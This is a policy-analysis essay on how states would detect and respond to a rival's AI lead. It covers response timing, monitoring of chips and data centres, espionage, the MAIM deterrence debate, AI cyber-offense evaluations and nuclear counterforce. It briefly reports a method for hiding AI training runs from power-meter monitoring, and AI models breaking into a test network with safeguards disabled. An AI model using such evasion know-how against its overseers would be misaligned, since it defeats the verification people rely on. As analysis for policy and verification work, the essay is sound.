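# Rival Detection of and Response to AI-Enabled Strategic Advantages

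## The steps between a rival's AI lead and a response

An AI-enabled strategic advantage is a lead in artificial intelligence that gives one state military or economic power over another, which the other would want to prevent or offset. Suppose American companies build AI systems that are far better than China's at finding weaknesses in military networks or designing new weapons, but the US government needs another year or two to use them in operations. China then has that time to steal the systems, sabotage the data centres, build its own systems, bargain, or go to war. Whether it would do any of these in time depends on China as much as on the technology. Its intelligence services have to notice the lead, its analysts have to understand it, and its leaders have to think of a response, agree on it and carry it out. The same would apply to the United States if China had the lead.

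### Basic terms

The leader is the state gaining the advantage, and the rival is the state that may detect it and respond. The largest lead anyone discusses is a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The definition comes from Coates, who doubts that sole possession of powerful AI would confer this advantage, because the holder would still have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could bear. Others expect an AI race to lead naturally to such an advantage, a view that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI systems take over AI research, a small lead grows until nobody can catch up, and the leader then builds weapons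 that cheaply neutralise its opponents' defences. A rival would also worry about much smaller advantages.

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a future shift in power, and a preemptive attack when it believes it is about to be attacked. Bombing a data centre two years before its AI systems could threaten anyone would be preventive. Writers on AI do not always distinguish the terms. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) is self-defeating. It uses "preemptive" for strikes that would come before the technology exists, though these are preventive on the usual definition.

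In game theory, a best response is the action that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given its beliefs about what the others will do. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes there is a 10% chance it will lose control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence instead, and it considers Chinese dominance as disastrous as losing control. Developing superintelligence is then the best response, because 10% is less than 20%. If the United States lowered its estimate for China to 5%, holding back would become the best response, even if the actual risk had not changed.

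Katzke and Futerman model the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, reverses the last two payoffs, but their argument only works with the version given here.) A state does best to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, since it gets 10 rather than 2, and to race if it expects the other to race, since it gets 1 rather than 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, meaning that each state's strategy is a best response to the other's, and the states' expectations determine which one they reach. In both equilibria, each state is right about what the other is doing, which is hard for governments to achieve by watching each other's data centres.

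### The five steps

To respond in time, the rival has to observe signs of the advance, interpret them correctly, identify an option, decide to take it, and carry it out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, cites a shorter list from a 1989 US government assessment of how to verify the START treaty on nuclear arms. That assessment separated collecting information, judging the strategic significance of cheating, and having countermeasures in time. The longer list divides the countermeasures step because a government can fail to think of an available countermeasure, or think of it and never agree to use it.

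Observation fails when the leader hides its work or when the work looks like ordinary commerce. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, since outsiders can monitor energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and the activity of researchers. They seem right that outsiders would notice a large project, but it is less clear that outsiders could tell how far it had got. Observation can also produce a false alarm about an advance that hasn't happened.

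Interpretation is probably the harder job. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so different parties are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. They also expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This is in slight tension with a line they quote from Donald Trump, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", though a president can want to win an AI race without believing in superintelligence. Patell and Guest distinguish three things a rival may be unsure of: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on track for one, and whether it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. A rival could be right about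 the first two and still think American intentions are more or less threatening than they are.

Next, the rival has to think of a way to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, discuss several. A state could steal the leader's models, which they say current cybersecurity cannot stop a state from doing. It could also sabotage or physically attack a data centre, which they think would likely halt work there almost immediately. This step fails when nobody thinks of the option, which is different from someone considering it and judging it hopeless.

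States can be slow to decide whether to use offensive cyber capabilities or substantially change their defensive posture, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), and people will probably want to stay involved in those decisions even if AI speeds up everything around them. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe the pressure this slowness created in exercises at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Participants advised the US government on its response to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work). Those who thought AGI gave its first developer an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to short-circuit its traditional processes.

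A government can also have a good option and enough time to use it, and still rationally decline. In Gan's model, two countries have agreed to pause. One secretly resumes, and the other finds out early enough to restart its own programme. With the model's baseline payoffs, restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6, so it restarts. Gan then replaces the baseline risks with those of the scenario behind the model, in which a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The country now prefers to keep waiting, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating, because the cheat has nothing to fear from discovery. The threat to restart becomes credible again only after about six months of safety research during the pause, when a race is survivable enough. Gan chose the payoffs, which are not estimates for real governments, but the argument does not depend on their exact values.

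The last step is carrying out the response, and for military hardware this may well be the slowest step. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a 2025 paper on defence planning, warns that systems critical for strategic defence generally take very long to change, and that if AI speeds up science, an adversary might find new ways to defeat those systems faster than anyone can modify them. Sabotage is quicker if it works, but Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks would work.

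### The timing condition

Each step takes time, and the time available is finite. The response window is the time between the first detectable sign of an advantage and the moment the leader can use it. If the rival takes the steps one after another, it responds in time only if

*detecting + interpreting + deciding + acting < response window*

with every term in months, say. There are five steps and only four delays because the search for an option counts here as part of deciding. A government that never thinks of one has, in effect, an infinite delay.

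In a hypothetical case, a rival needs 4 months to detect an advance, 3 to interpret it, 2 to decide and 6 to act, a total of 15 months. Its response would come three months late if the window were 12 months, but if the window were 24 months, the same rival would have nine months to spare, with no gain in competence.

In the 12-month case, the rival would respond too late even if its leaders decided instantly, because the other steps take 13 months. Halving the time needed to act cuts the total to exactly 12 months, which still fails the condition. Overlapping the steps saves more time. If the rival starts preparing on the day it detects the advance, the 6 months of preparation run alongside the 5 months of interpreting and deciding, and the total falls to 10 months. However, the rival would then be preparing, perhaps visibly, for a threat it does not yet understand.

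Gan has published a version of the condition with the roles reversed. Both countries have paused, and the country that is ahead has to detect a secret advance by the country behind. The country ahead keeps its lead if the time to detect the advance (*D*) plus the time to restart (*ℓ*) is less than the time the other country needs to catch up. If the pause is due to end before that response would arrive, the time left in the pause replaces *D* + *ℓ*. The model has no term for interpretation because it assumes that any finding is true and that everyone understands it.

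Gan adds that the time to respond can shrink during a pause even if the capability gap stays the same. In the model's illustrative calibration, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it cheated a year in, and 5.74 months if it cheated after two years. Its stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme launched later runs faster. An inspectorate that takes ten months to detect cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. Gan concludes that the visible gap is a poor measure of the time to respond, and that this time is even shorter between more equal countries. A country six months behind with the same computing power as the leader, for example, catches up in 4.4 months.

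The length of real windows is disputed. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that in a rapid "intelligence explosion" a lead of months could be decisive. When such a short window closed, a rival with the invented delays above would still be interpreting its evidence or would not have noticed anything. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, the window is much longer. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter issue on a RAND study of preventive attack, notes that states would then feel they had time to catch up. The rival with 24 months therefore has less reason to hurry and may not finish in 15.

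### What a wrong guess costs the leader

A leader in AI that wrongly expects no response may provoke a war. Patell and Guest stress that the advantage need not be real, because foreign governments that perceive a severe enough threat may decide that the risk of nuclear escalation is worth taking. Katzke and Futerman describe how a rival might decide to attack. It might reason that an all-out war would be as bad as submission, but that a limited attack on chip factories and data centres, by cyber or conventional means or conceivably with tactical nuclear weapons, might not escalate.

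The opposite error, wrongly expecting a response, is easier to overlook. A leader that makes it may slow down or give up a lead that nobody was going to contest, or it may strike first. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asks whether AGI could tempt states into war, both to secure its advantages for themselves and to deny them to others. Clark's commentary on the RAND study emphasizes that the leading state may attack to keep others from catching up if it believes the technology is immensely powerful. Between nuclear powers, a needless war looks far worse than a needless concession. Proponents of the dominance doctrine would dispute that, because they think a state that concedes the lead may also lose everything.

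### The informed, rational rival

Much of the argument about AI and war skips these steps and relies on a rival that knows what is going on and acts sensibly on it. People who argue for racing say that the other side understands the stakes and will get there first unless their own side hurries. In Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a well-known argument for deterrence, rivals respond to any aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, as summarised in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025).

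Katzke and Futerman are unusually open about their assumptions. They write that the argument for racing requires states to be rational to some extent and well informed about the strategic implications of superintelligence, and that they "assume (but do not argue for)" both conditions. This is reasonable because their paper is an internal critique. It accepts the premises of the argument for racing and concludes that an informed, rational rival would see the leader's project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. They allow three ways for a leader to race without a serious risk of great-power war. The rival might not have recognized the strategic importance of superintelligence, in which case, they say, the leader had no reason to race. The leader might keep its progress secret, which they think unlikely. Or the rival might believe that it can win, which requires a race so close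 that the leader has no margin left for safety.

This is a fair answer to the racers, though the reply about the sleeping rival is too quick. A leader might race while its rival is asleep because it expects the rival to wake up in three years, or because it wants the advantage for its own sake. The argument is of little use for forecasting how an actual government would behave, because it assumes that behaviour as a premise. Rendall and colleagues, who cite the paper, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over ostensibly harmless activity. They think a state might still run the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, and that it would be especially likely to if the other side's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. The state's response would then depend heavily on whether it could tell that such an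 explosion was under way.

The assumption that a government is informed and rational also covers only some of the steps. Those qualities help it interpret the signs and choose well among the options it has thought of, but they don't speed up preparing a sabotage team or building a data centre. A rival could understand the leader's project perfectly and want to stop it, but need fifteen months to act when it has only twelve.

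## What a rival can observe of another state's AI progress

The response window opens at the first detectable sign of an advance, and some signs appear much earlier than others. A satellite can photograph a data centre a year or more before anyone trains a model in it, but a better training method may stay unknown until the resulting model goes on sale, or longer. Most early evidence concerns inputs such as chips, buildings and electricity. Governments depend on company publications and espionage to learn what a rival's AI can do.

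### Chips

Companies need chips before they can train AI models, so chip supply is among the earliest evidence of a state's AI progress. Analysts estimate it from company accounts, customs records and production figures, usually in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, estimates China's total at about 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The total includes roughly 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers, 460,000 bought legally abroad, 452,000 smuggled and just over a million that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. A separate estimate, based on how much computing power China's AI models would need, produced nearly the same figure, but the article's estimate is still meant to be reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

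Legal purchases are the easiest part of a state's computing power to count because the sellers are publicly traded companies. Rented computing power is the hardest to count, and none of the four major American cloud providers would tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies.

Smuggling is nearly as hard to observe. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, gives a higher estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026): 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations, from indictments and press investigations, add up to nearly 300,000. The rest of the estimate depends on what share of smuggling becomes public, which Epoch AI can only place between 10% and 80%. The allegations also come late. In the largest case, US officials held shipments to a suspected front company long before an indictment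 made the case public, so a government may know much more than outside analysts.

Chip supply is more useful for setting an upper limit. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia in 2028 even if it smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as it could get at home. An American analyst who accepts that calculation can rule out Huawei matching Nvidia in 2028 without knowing how much memory it smuggles in. The analyst would still not know who had the chips or how they were using them.

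### Construction and electricity

Large data centres are easy to spot for someone who knows where to look. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts recognise them by the cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation outside. They estimate how much electricity the chips can draw by counting the cooling units and fans and calculating how much heat these could remove. Epoch AI thinks the estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. Errors can be larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. They once mistook condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

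Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Its buildings are nearly identical, but those in one zone have so few cooling towers that they probably don't house powerful AI chips. Four buildings elsewhere on the campus have dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment. Some images show water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured ghost images of moving fans, so at least part of the site is running. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to infer what was inside, and concluded that three buildings were operating with about 113,000 Huawei chips. These would have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, or roughly 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

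Their 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. They published in November, almost three months after the August satellite images. This is impressive for outsiders working from commercial photographs, and an intelligence service with its own satellites should be quicker. It would still have to guess at the chips unless it had a source in the building.

Data center construction is giving rivals less and less warning. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China routinely delivers 100 MW facilities in under 12 months. An Arabic-language Lebanon24 article, drawing on satellite images that Al Jazeera examined, describes a campus at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia that was farmland and a small village in July 2025. The developer handed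 over a first phase of about 200 MW some 15 months later. A rival that needed 15 months to respond would have had to notice the site almost as soon as work began to be ready when it opened, although training a model there would take additional time.

Noticing a new data centre site early is difficult. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that ordinary satellite photographs are good for following construction at a known location, but poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch or monitoring them once they are running. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news report or a social media post, and only then looks for it in overhead images. It estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The database often misses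 sites below 100 MW. It also often fails to identify tenants, because the contracts under which AI companies rent computing power are often secret.

Estimates of national totals are even less reliable. Published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues, whose own count is over 24 gigawatts (GW). Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues put the installed total at 32 GW in *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*. These figures cover data centres of every kind, so even an accurate total would not show how much of the capacity runs AI.

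A state could try to hide a large AI data centre by disguising it as another industrial site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city and needs transmission lines that satellites can see. But aluminium smelters need similar lines, and the proposal suggests that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to check that none is a disguised data centre. A state could also generate the power on site and avoid the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 catalogue of detection methods, estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply.

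Underwater sites are possible too, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that they would be feasible for a training run on 100,000 H100s only under demanding conditions. Few factories make the pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions, so the construction would be easier to detect than the finished site. Using an ordinary industrial building looks simpler, because the equipment can arrive in normal shipments and people going to work there would not attract attention. A rival might do better to track the suppliers, since data centres need many specialised components besides chips, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes.

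Small data centres need little concealment. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds nothing in their electricity use that would let an outside observer distinguish them from hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses, which also draw power around the clock. At 130 MW per 100,000 chips, a 10 MW site could run about 7,700 H100s.

Even at a known site, a photograph can't show whether computers are training a new model or running a finished one for customers (inference), but an electricity meter can. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a test that detects, within a day, most training runs hidden in a declared inference workload. The best evasion method the researchers found escapes detection after a day in about one run in seven, but needs 93% more computing power to produce an equally good model. Installing a meter is plausible under a treaty, but otherwise only if the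 rival can get access to the site or its electricity supplier.

### Released models, company statements and hiring

A rival can test another state's AI models for itself only once they are released. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, cites some assessments that put open Chinese models three to six months behind the best American systems, while Epoch AI's broader estimate is closer to seven months. These comparisons cover only released models, and a company's best model may be unreleased.

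According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic appears to have used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before releasing them, and OpenAI appears to have done the same with GPT-5.5. Companies may also never release a model, or show it only to a few outside experts. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected a public release. One described how a company could train a large model, never release it, and sell only cheaper models that had learned from it. Commercial pressure, leaks and a culture of boasting make it harder to keep such models secret.

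A public benchmark score is therefore closer to a lower limit on the capability of the company's best model than to an estimate of it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) observes that it is especially hard for outsiders to judge how far above that limit the company is. This matters most if the unreleased model is doing AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls internal use "upstream" of public release because it shapes which systems exist later and how soon. A rival that waited for the release could miss the period when the lead was growing fastest.

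Papers and technical reports also leave gaps. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* reports that at least 40% of top models come with no indication of the hardware their developers used. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has reportedly trained models on Huawei chips but has not disclosed this in its technical reports. An American official would therefore learn little from these documents about whether Chinese developers could manage without Nvidia.

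Companies' statements about their plans come early, but they are often wrong. On 21 April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its site in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in images from that month, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna also moved its expected date from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026. A rival that relied on the announcement would have overestimated the site's progress. Public records can instead lead a rival to underestimate a site. Aerial photographs of xAI's site in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permits for 15.

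Hiring is a weaker sign. A wave of recruitment can reveal a new line of work well before there is a product, but not whether the work will succeed. A company can also move existing staff to a secret project without advertising any jobs.

### Espionage

A rival has to rely on espionage to learn about an unreleased model or an unpublished training method. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists spies, whistleblowers, unintentional leaks, and cyber operations against AI developers, data centres and chip producers. A well-placed source could report an advance within days. But a source in one laboratory may know nothing about another, and a method that only a handful of people understand is easier to keep secret than a building. How much the United States and China learn this way is secret, so published estimates of what can be detected probably understate what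 governments know, by an amount outsiders cannot measure.

### Arnold's four problems

Under MAIM, states must detect a rival's bid for AI dominance before they can sabotage it. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published by the online magazine AI Frontiers, argues that they will often fail to detect it, for four reasons.

One difficulty is that the proxies for AI progress are poor. The paper that proposed MAIM emphasises computing power, chips and data centres, but progress may come from new algorithms, new model architectures or more efficient learning from data. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose low cost surprised US policymakers in January 2025. A new method that halves the computation needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, without any change at the data centre.

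Measuring computing power in H100-equivalents can also mislead. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, has a low H100-equivalent rating, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference. Inputs seem a better guide to how widely a state could use an AI system than to how good the system is. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States.

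A laboratory might also achieve a breakthrough and use it before a rival had clear intelligence about it. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff", in which superintelligence emerges within minutes, hours or days, and doubts that espionage or verification could work that quickly. A state that feared this might attack on early and doubtful evidence.

AI development is also hard to monitor because it is dispersed. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced models, some at several sites, and so are European companies. An intelligence service has to cover them all because any of them could make a breakthrough.

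Finally, spying provokes the rival. Monitoring a rival's AI requires much the same access as stealing it, so the target has good reason to suspect theft. Arnold expects both sides to respond with extreme secrecy and more counterespionage, which would make observation even harder.

In his example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington activates its sabotage plans, and China may retaliate. In his example of a miss, American spy agencies overlook a powerful new model architecture, and China gets superintelligence first. The false alarm is a failure of interpretation. The Americans counted the chips correctly but misread their purpose, so better satellites would not have helped. Better sources might have prevented the miss, provided that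 someone recognised the architecture as important.

### The reply by Hendrycks and Khoja

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the MAIM paper, and Adam Khoja answered its critics a month later in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for transparency and verification would help. This is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it does not improve the evidence states have about each other's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja also agree that poor visibility could plausibly push states into early or miscalculated escalation.

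Their best answer is that a rival would have time to disrupt the dangerous phase. They expect this phase to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously, and they say most projections give it months to years to produce superintelligence. Delaney broadly agrees, and thinks a sudden jump in capabilities would be surprising given fairly steady progress so far. But a rival can use that time only if it notices the recursion beginning, and the recursion would begin inside a laboratory, quite possibly with a model that nobody outside had used.

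Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is weaker on proxies. A recursion, in which AI develops better AI, is a more relevant warning sign than a large stock of chips, but it is also much harder to observe. They can point to the "remarkably lax" security at most laboratories, which gives well-resourced states access to their information. That access would help a spy find a new algorithm, but it is hard to base a lasting arrangement on it, because a leader that took the threat seriously would improve its security.

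Advanced AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. This makes it harder to hide a large training run by spreading it across many sites, but an intelligence service would still have to follow the research at a dozen or more laboratories.

On provocation, they observe that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology as part of their job. This is true, but states may tolerate routine spying less when they believe their survival is at stake. Inspections would be less provocative if the states agreed to them, and the power-meter test suggests that some of the technology is becoming practical, but the states would still have to reach that agreement.

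### What the United States and China can see of each other

China can probably observe American AI progress more easily than the United States can observe China's. American local governments often publish data-centre permits online, sometimes with blueprints and the number of buildings planned, and American executives announce their projects on social media. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, partly because China places far fewer restrictions on domestic counterintelligence. In most discussions of a decisive advantage the United States is the leader, so China, which probably has the better view, is the state that has to detect the advance.

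The United States has some advantages of its own. Leading Chinese companies increasingly release open models, which American researchers can download and examine. More than a third of the computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate is in data centres outside China, and the article argues that the US government could learn much more about this share by requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. Computing power inside China is harder to observe. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of the country's delivered data-centre capacity, but Everlyn and colleagues note that it is a private company, several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most of the primary sources are in Chinese. Carlos Perez, a security specialist whom The Cipher Brief interviewed, says the United States has "limited visibility" into Chinese models that are not public,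 so the real gap between American and Chinese models could be smaller or larger than published comparisons suggest.

### Detecting a programme and judging its effects

Even if a Chinese intelligence service knew how many chips every American laboratory had and could read the results of every internal test, it would still have to work out how the systems would affect the balance of power. Delaney argues that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than tracking its development through espionage, so China could have an accurate picture of American AI and still miss its implications. He also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If they were wrong, China might be working on other designs when the American approach succeeded. Delaney nevertheless estimates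 a 70% or so chance that China would expect a unilateral American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally, because he expects China's awareness to grow as the technology advances.

Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident. They say that many American national security analysts already understand the stakes and that one should assume Chinese analysts are just as alert. They may be right about the analysts, but a government's judgment also depends on whether its leaders believe its analysts.

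People who agree on the size of a lead can still disagree about how much it matters. The Cipher Brief calls an American lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive in an intelligence explosion. A more precise estimate of the lead would not settle this disagreement, which is about what a few months' lead would make possible.

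## How long a lead takes to become usable, and what a rival can do meanwhile

The value of a few months' lead depends on what the leader does with it. An AI system that can break into computer networks is useful almost as soon as it exists. To overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, a state would also have to build satellites, interceptors and underwater drones, which takes years. Faster economic growth may take longer still to produce a large advantage, and there may be no identifiable date when that advantage becomes decisive.

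### Cyber operations

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated computer network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network imitates a company's network used for sensitive research. It has modern protections, including security software on its machines, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. Each AI model started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to take control of the research computers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

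A real operation would be harder than AISI's test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the Windows defences, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, cautions that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. In a separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. It scored 52% for evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

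OpenAI nevertheless placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level of its safety framework. It defines this level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. This is hard to reconcile with Irregular's finding unless the two organisations mean different things by "hardened".

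The pace of improvement is easier to agree on. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's November 2025 estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, and two new models then beat that trend. In the spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated network in six of ten attempts. By December, OpenAI's models were reliably breaking into a well-protected one. If a rival had planned its defences around the November estimate, those plans would have been badly out of date within months.

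A leader could put such a model to work within days of finishing it. Turning break-ins into a strategic advantage would take longer, because the leader would need lasting access to many important networks at once, and each intrusion risks discovery. The delay is probably weeks for ordinary companies and government offices, and months or more for the best-protected military systems. If the leader keeps the model secret, the first sign a rival could detect might be the attack itself, which would leave the rival none of that time to respond.

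The rival's best protection is to fix its systems before it knows of a specific threat. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the British government has cut the time it takes to fix known vulnerabilities from 50 days to eight, and has used advanced AI to find and repair more than 400 flaws. Eight days is still about twelve times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. Haigh advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours.

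### Overcoming nuclear deterrence

Nuclear-armed states deter each other because each expects to be able to retaliate after an attack. To remove that ability in a disarming strike, an attacker would have to destroy missile silos, find and destroy submarines at sea and mobile launchers (trucks that carry nuclear missiles), keep the enemy's commanders from ordering a launch in time, and intercept any missiles that were still launched. It would have to do nearly all of this at once, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

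Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a state with a large AI lead could become capable of a disarming strike by the mid-2030s. He thinks such a strike has so far been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. But if AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000 for one side only, that side could afford to build more interceptors than the other has missiles.

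Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten, mostly by automating engineering and office work. He supports this with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28–48% of their money on research and development, 21–22% on administration, and 31–51% on production, including materials and technicians. But even if AI made research and administration free, costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, production would also have to become 70–80% cheaper. Pimpale does expect components to get cheaper. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

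With cheaper hardware, the leader could build radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and a missile shield in space. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale envisions a shield of about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The United States now has 44 interceptors on the ground, each with a 55% chance of a hit, so they would stop about 24 missiles on average. Pimpale estimates that the leader would need two to five years to build its systems after gaining a sufficient AI lead.

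Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview that AI will help with parts of a disarming strike, but that the attacker would need to be almost certain every part would work. The attacker could also never rehearse the strike against the real targets. The defender only has to add doubt, which it can often do cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building decoy launchers, or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

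Submarines are the hardest targets, because seawater blocks radar and other electromagnetic signals, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only using AI to process passive sonar improves detection, and only incrementally. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Pimpale, by contrast, relies on satellites that can detect a submarine's wake in certain conditions. Sanchez's conclusion is more convincing for technology that anyone can describe today, but it may not hold if AI greatly speeds up science.

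Attacking the command system would not reliably prevent retaliation either. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, where a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which may order a launch if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically. The two sides disagree less here than they seem to, since Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks could delay a response and Pimpale expects them to confuse or slow the warning system rather than disable it.

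Winter-Levy and Pimpale differ more on missile defence. Winter-Levy cites a US plan that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale's tenfold saving would cut the cost to $350 billion, but the system would still be too small to stop Russia's missiles.

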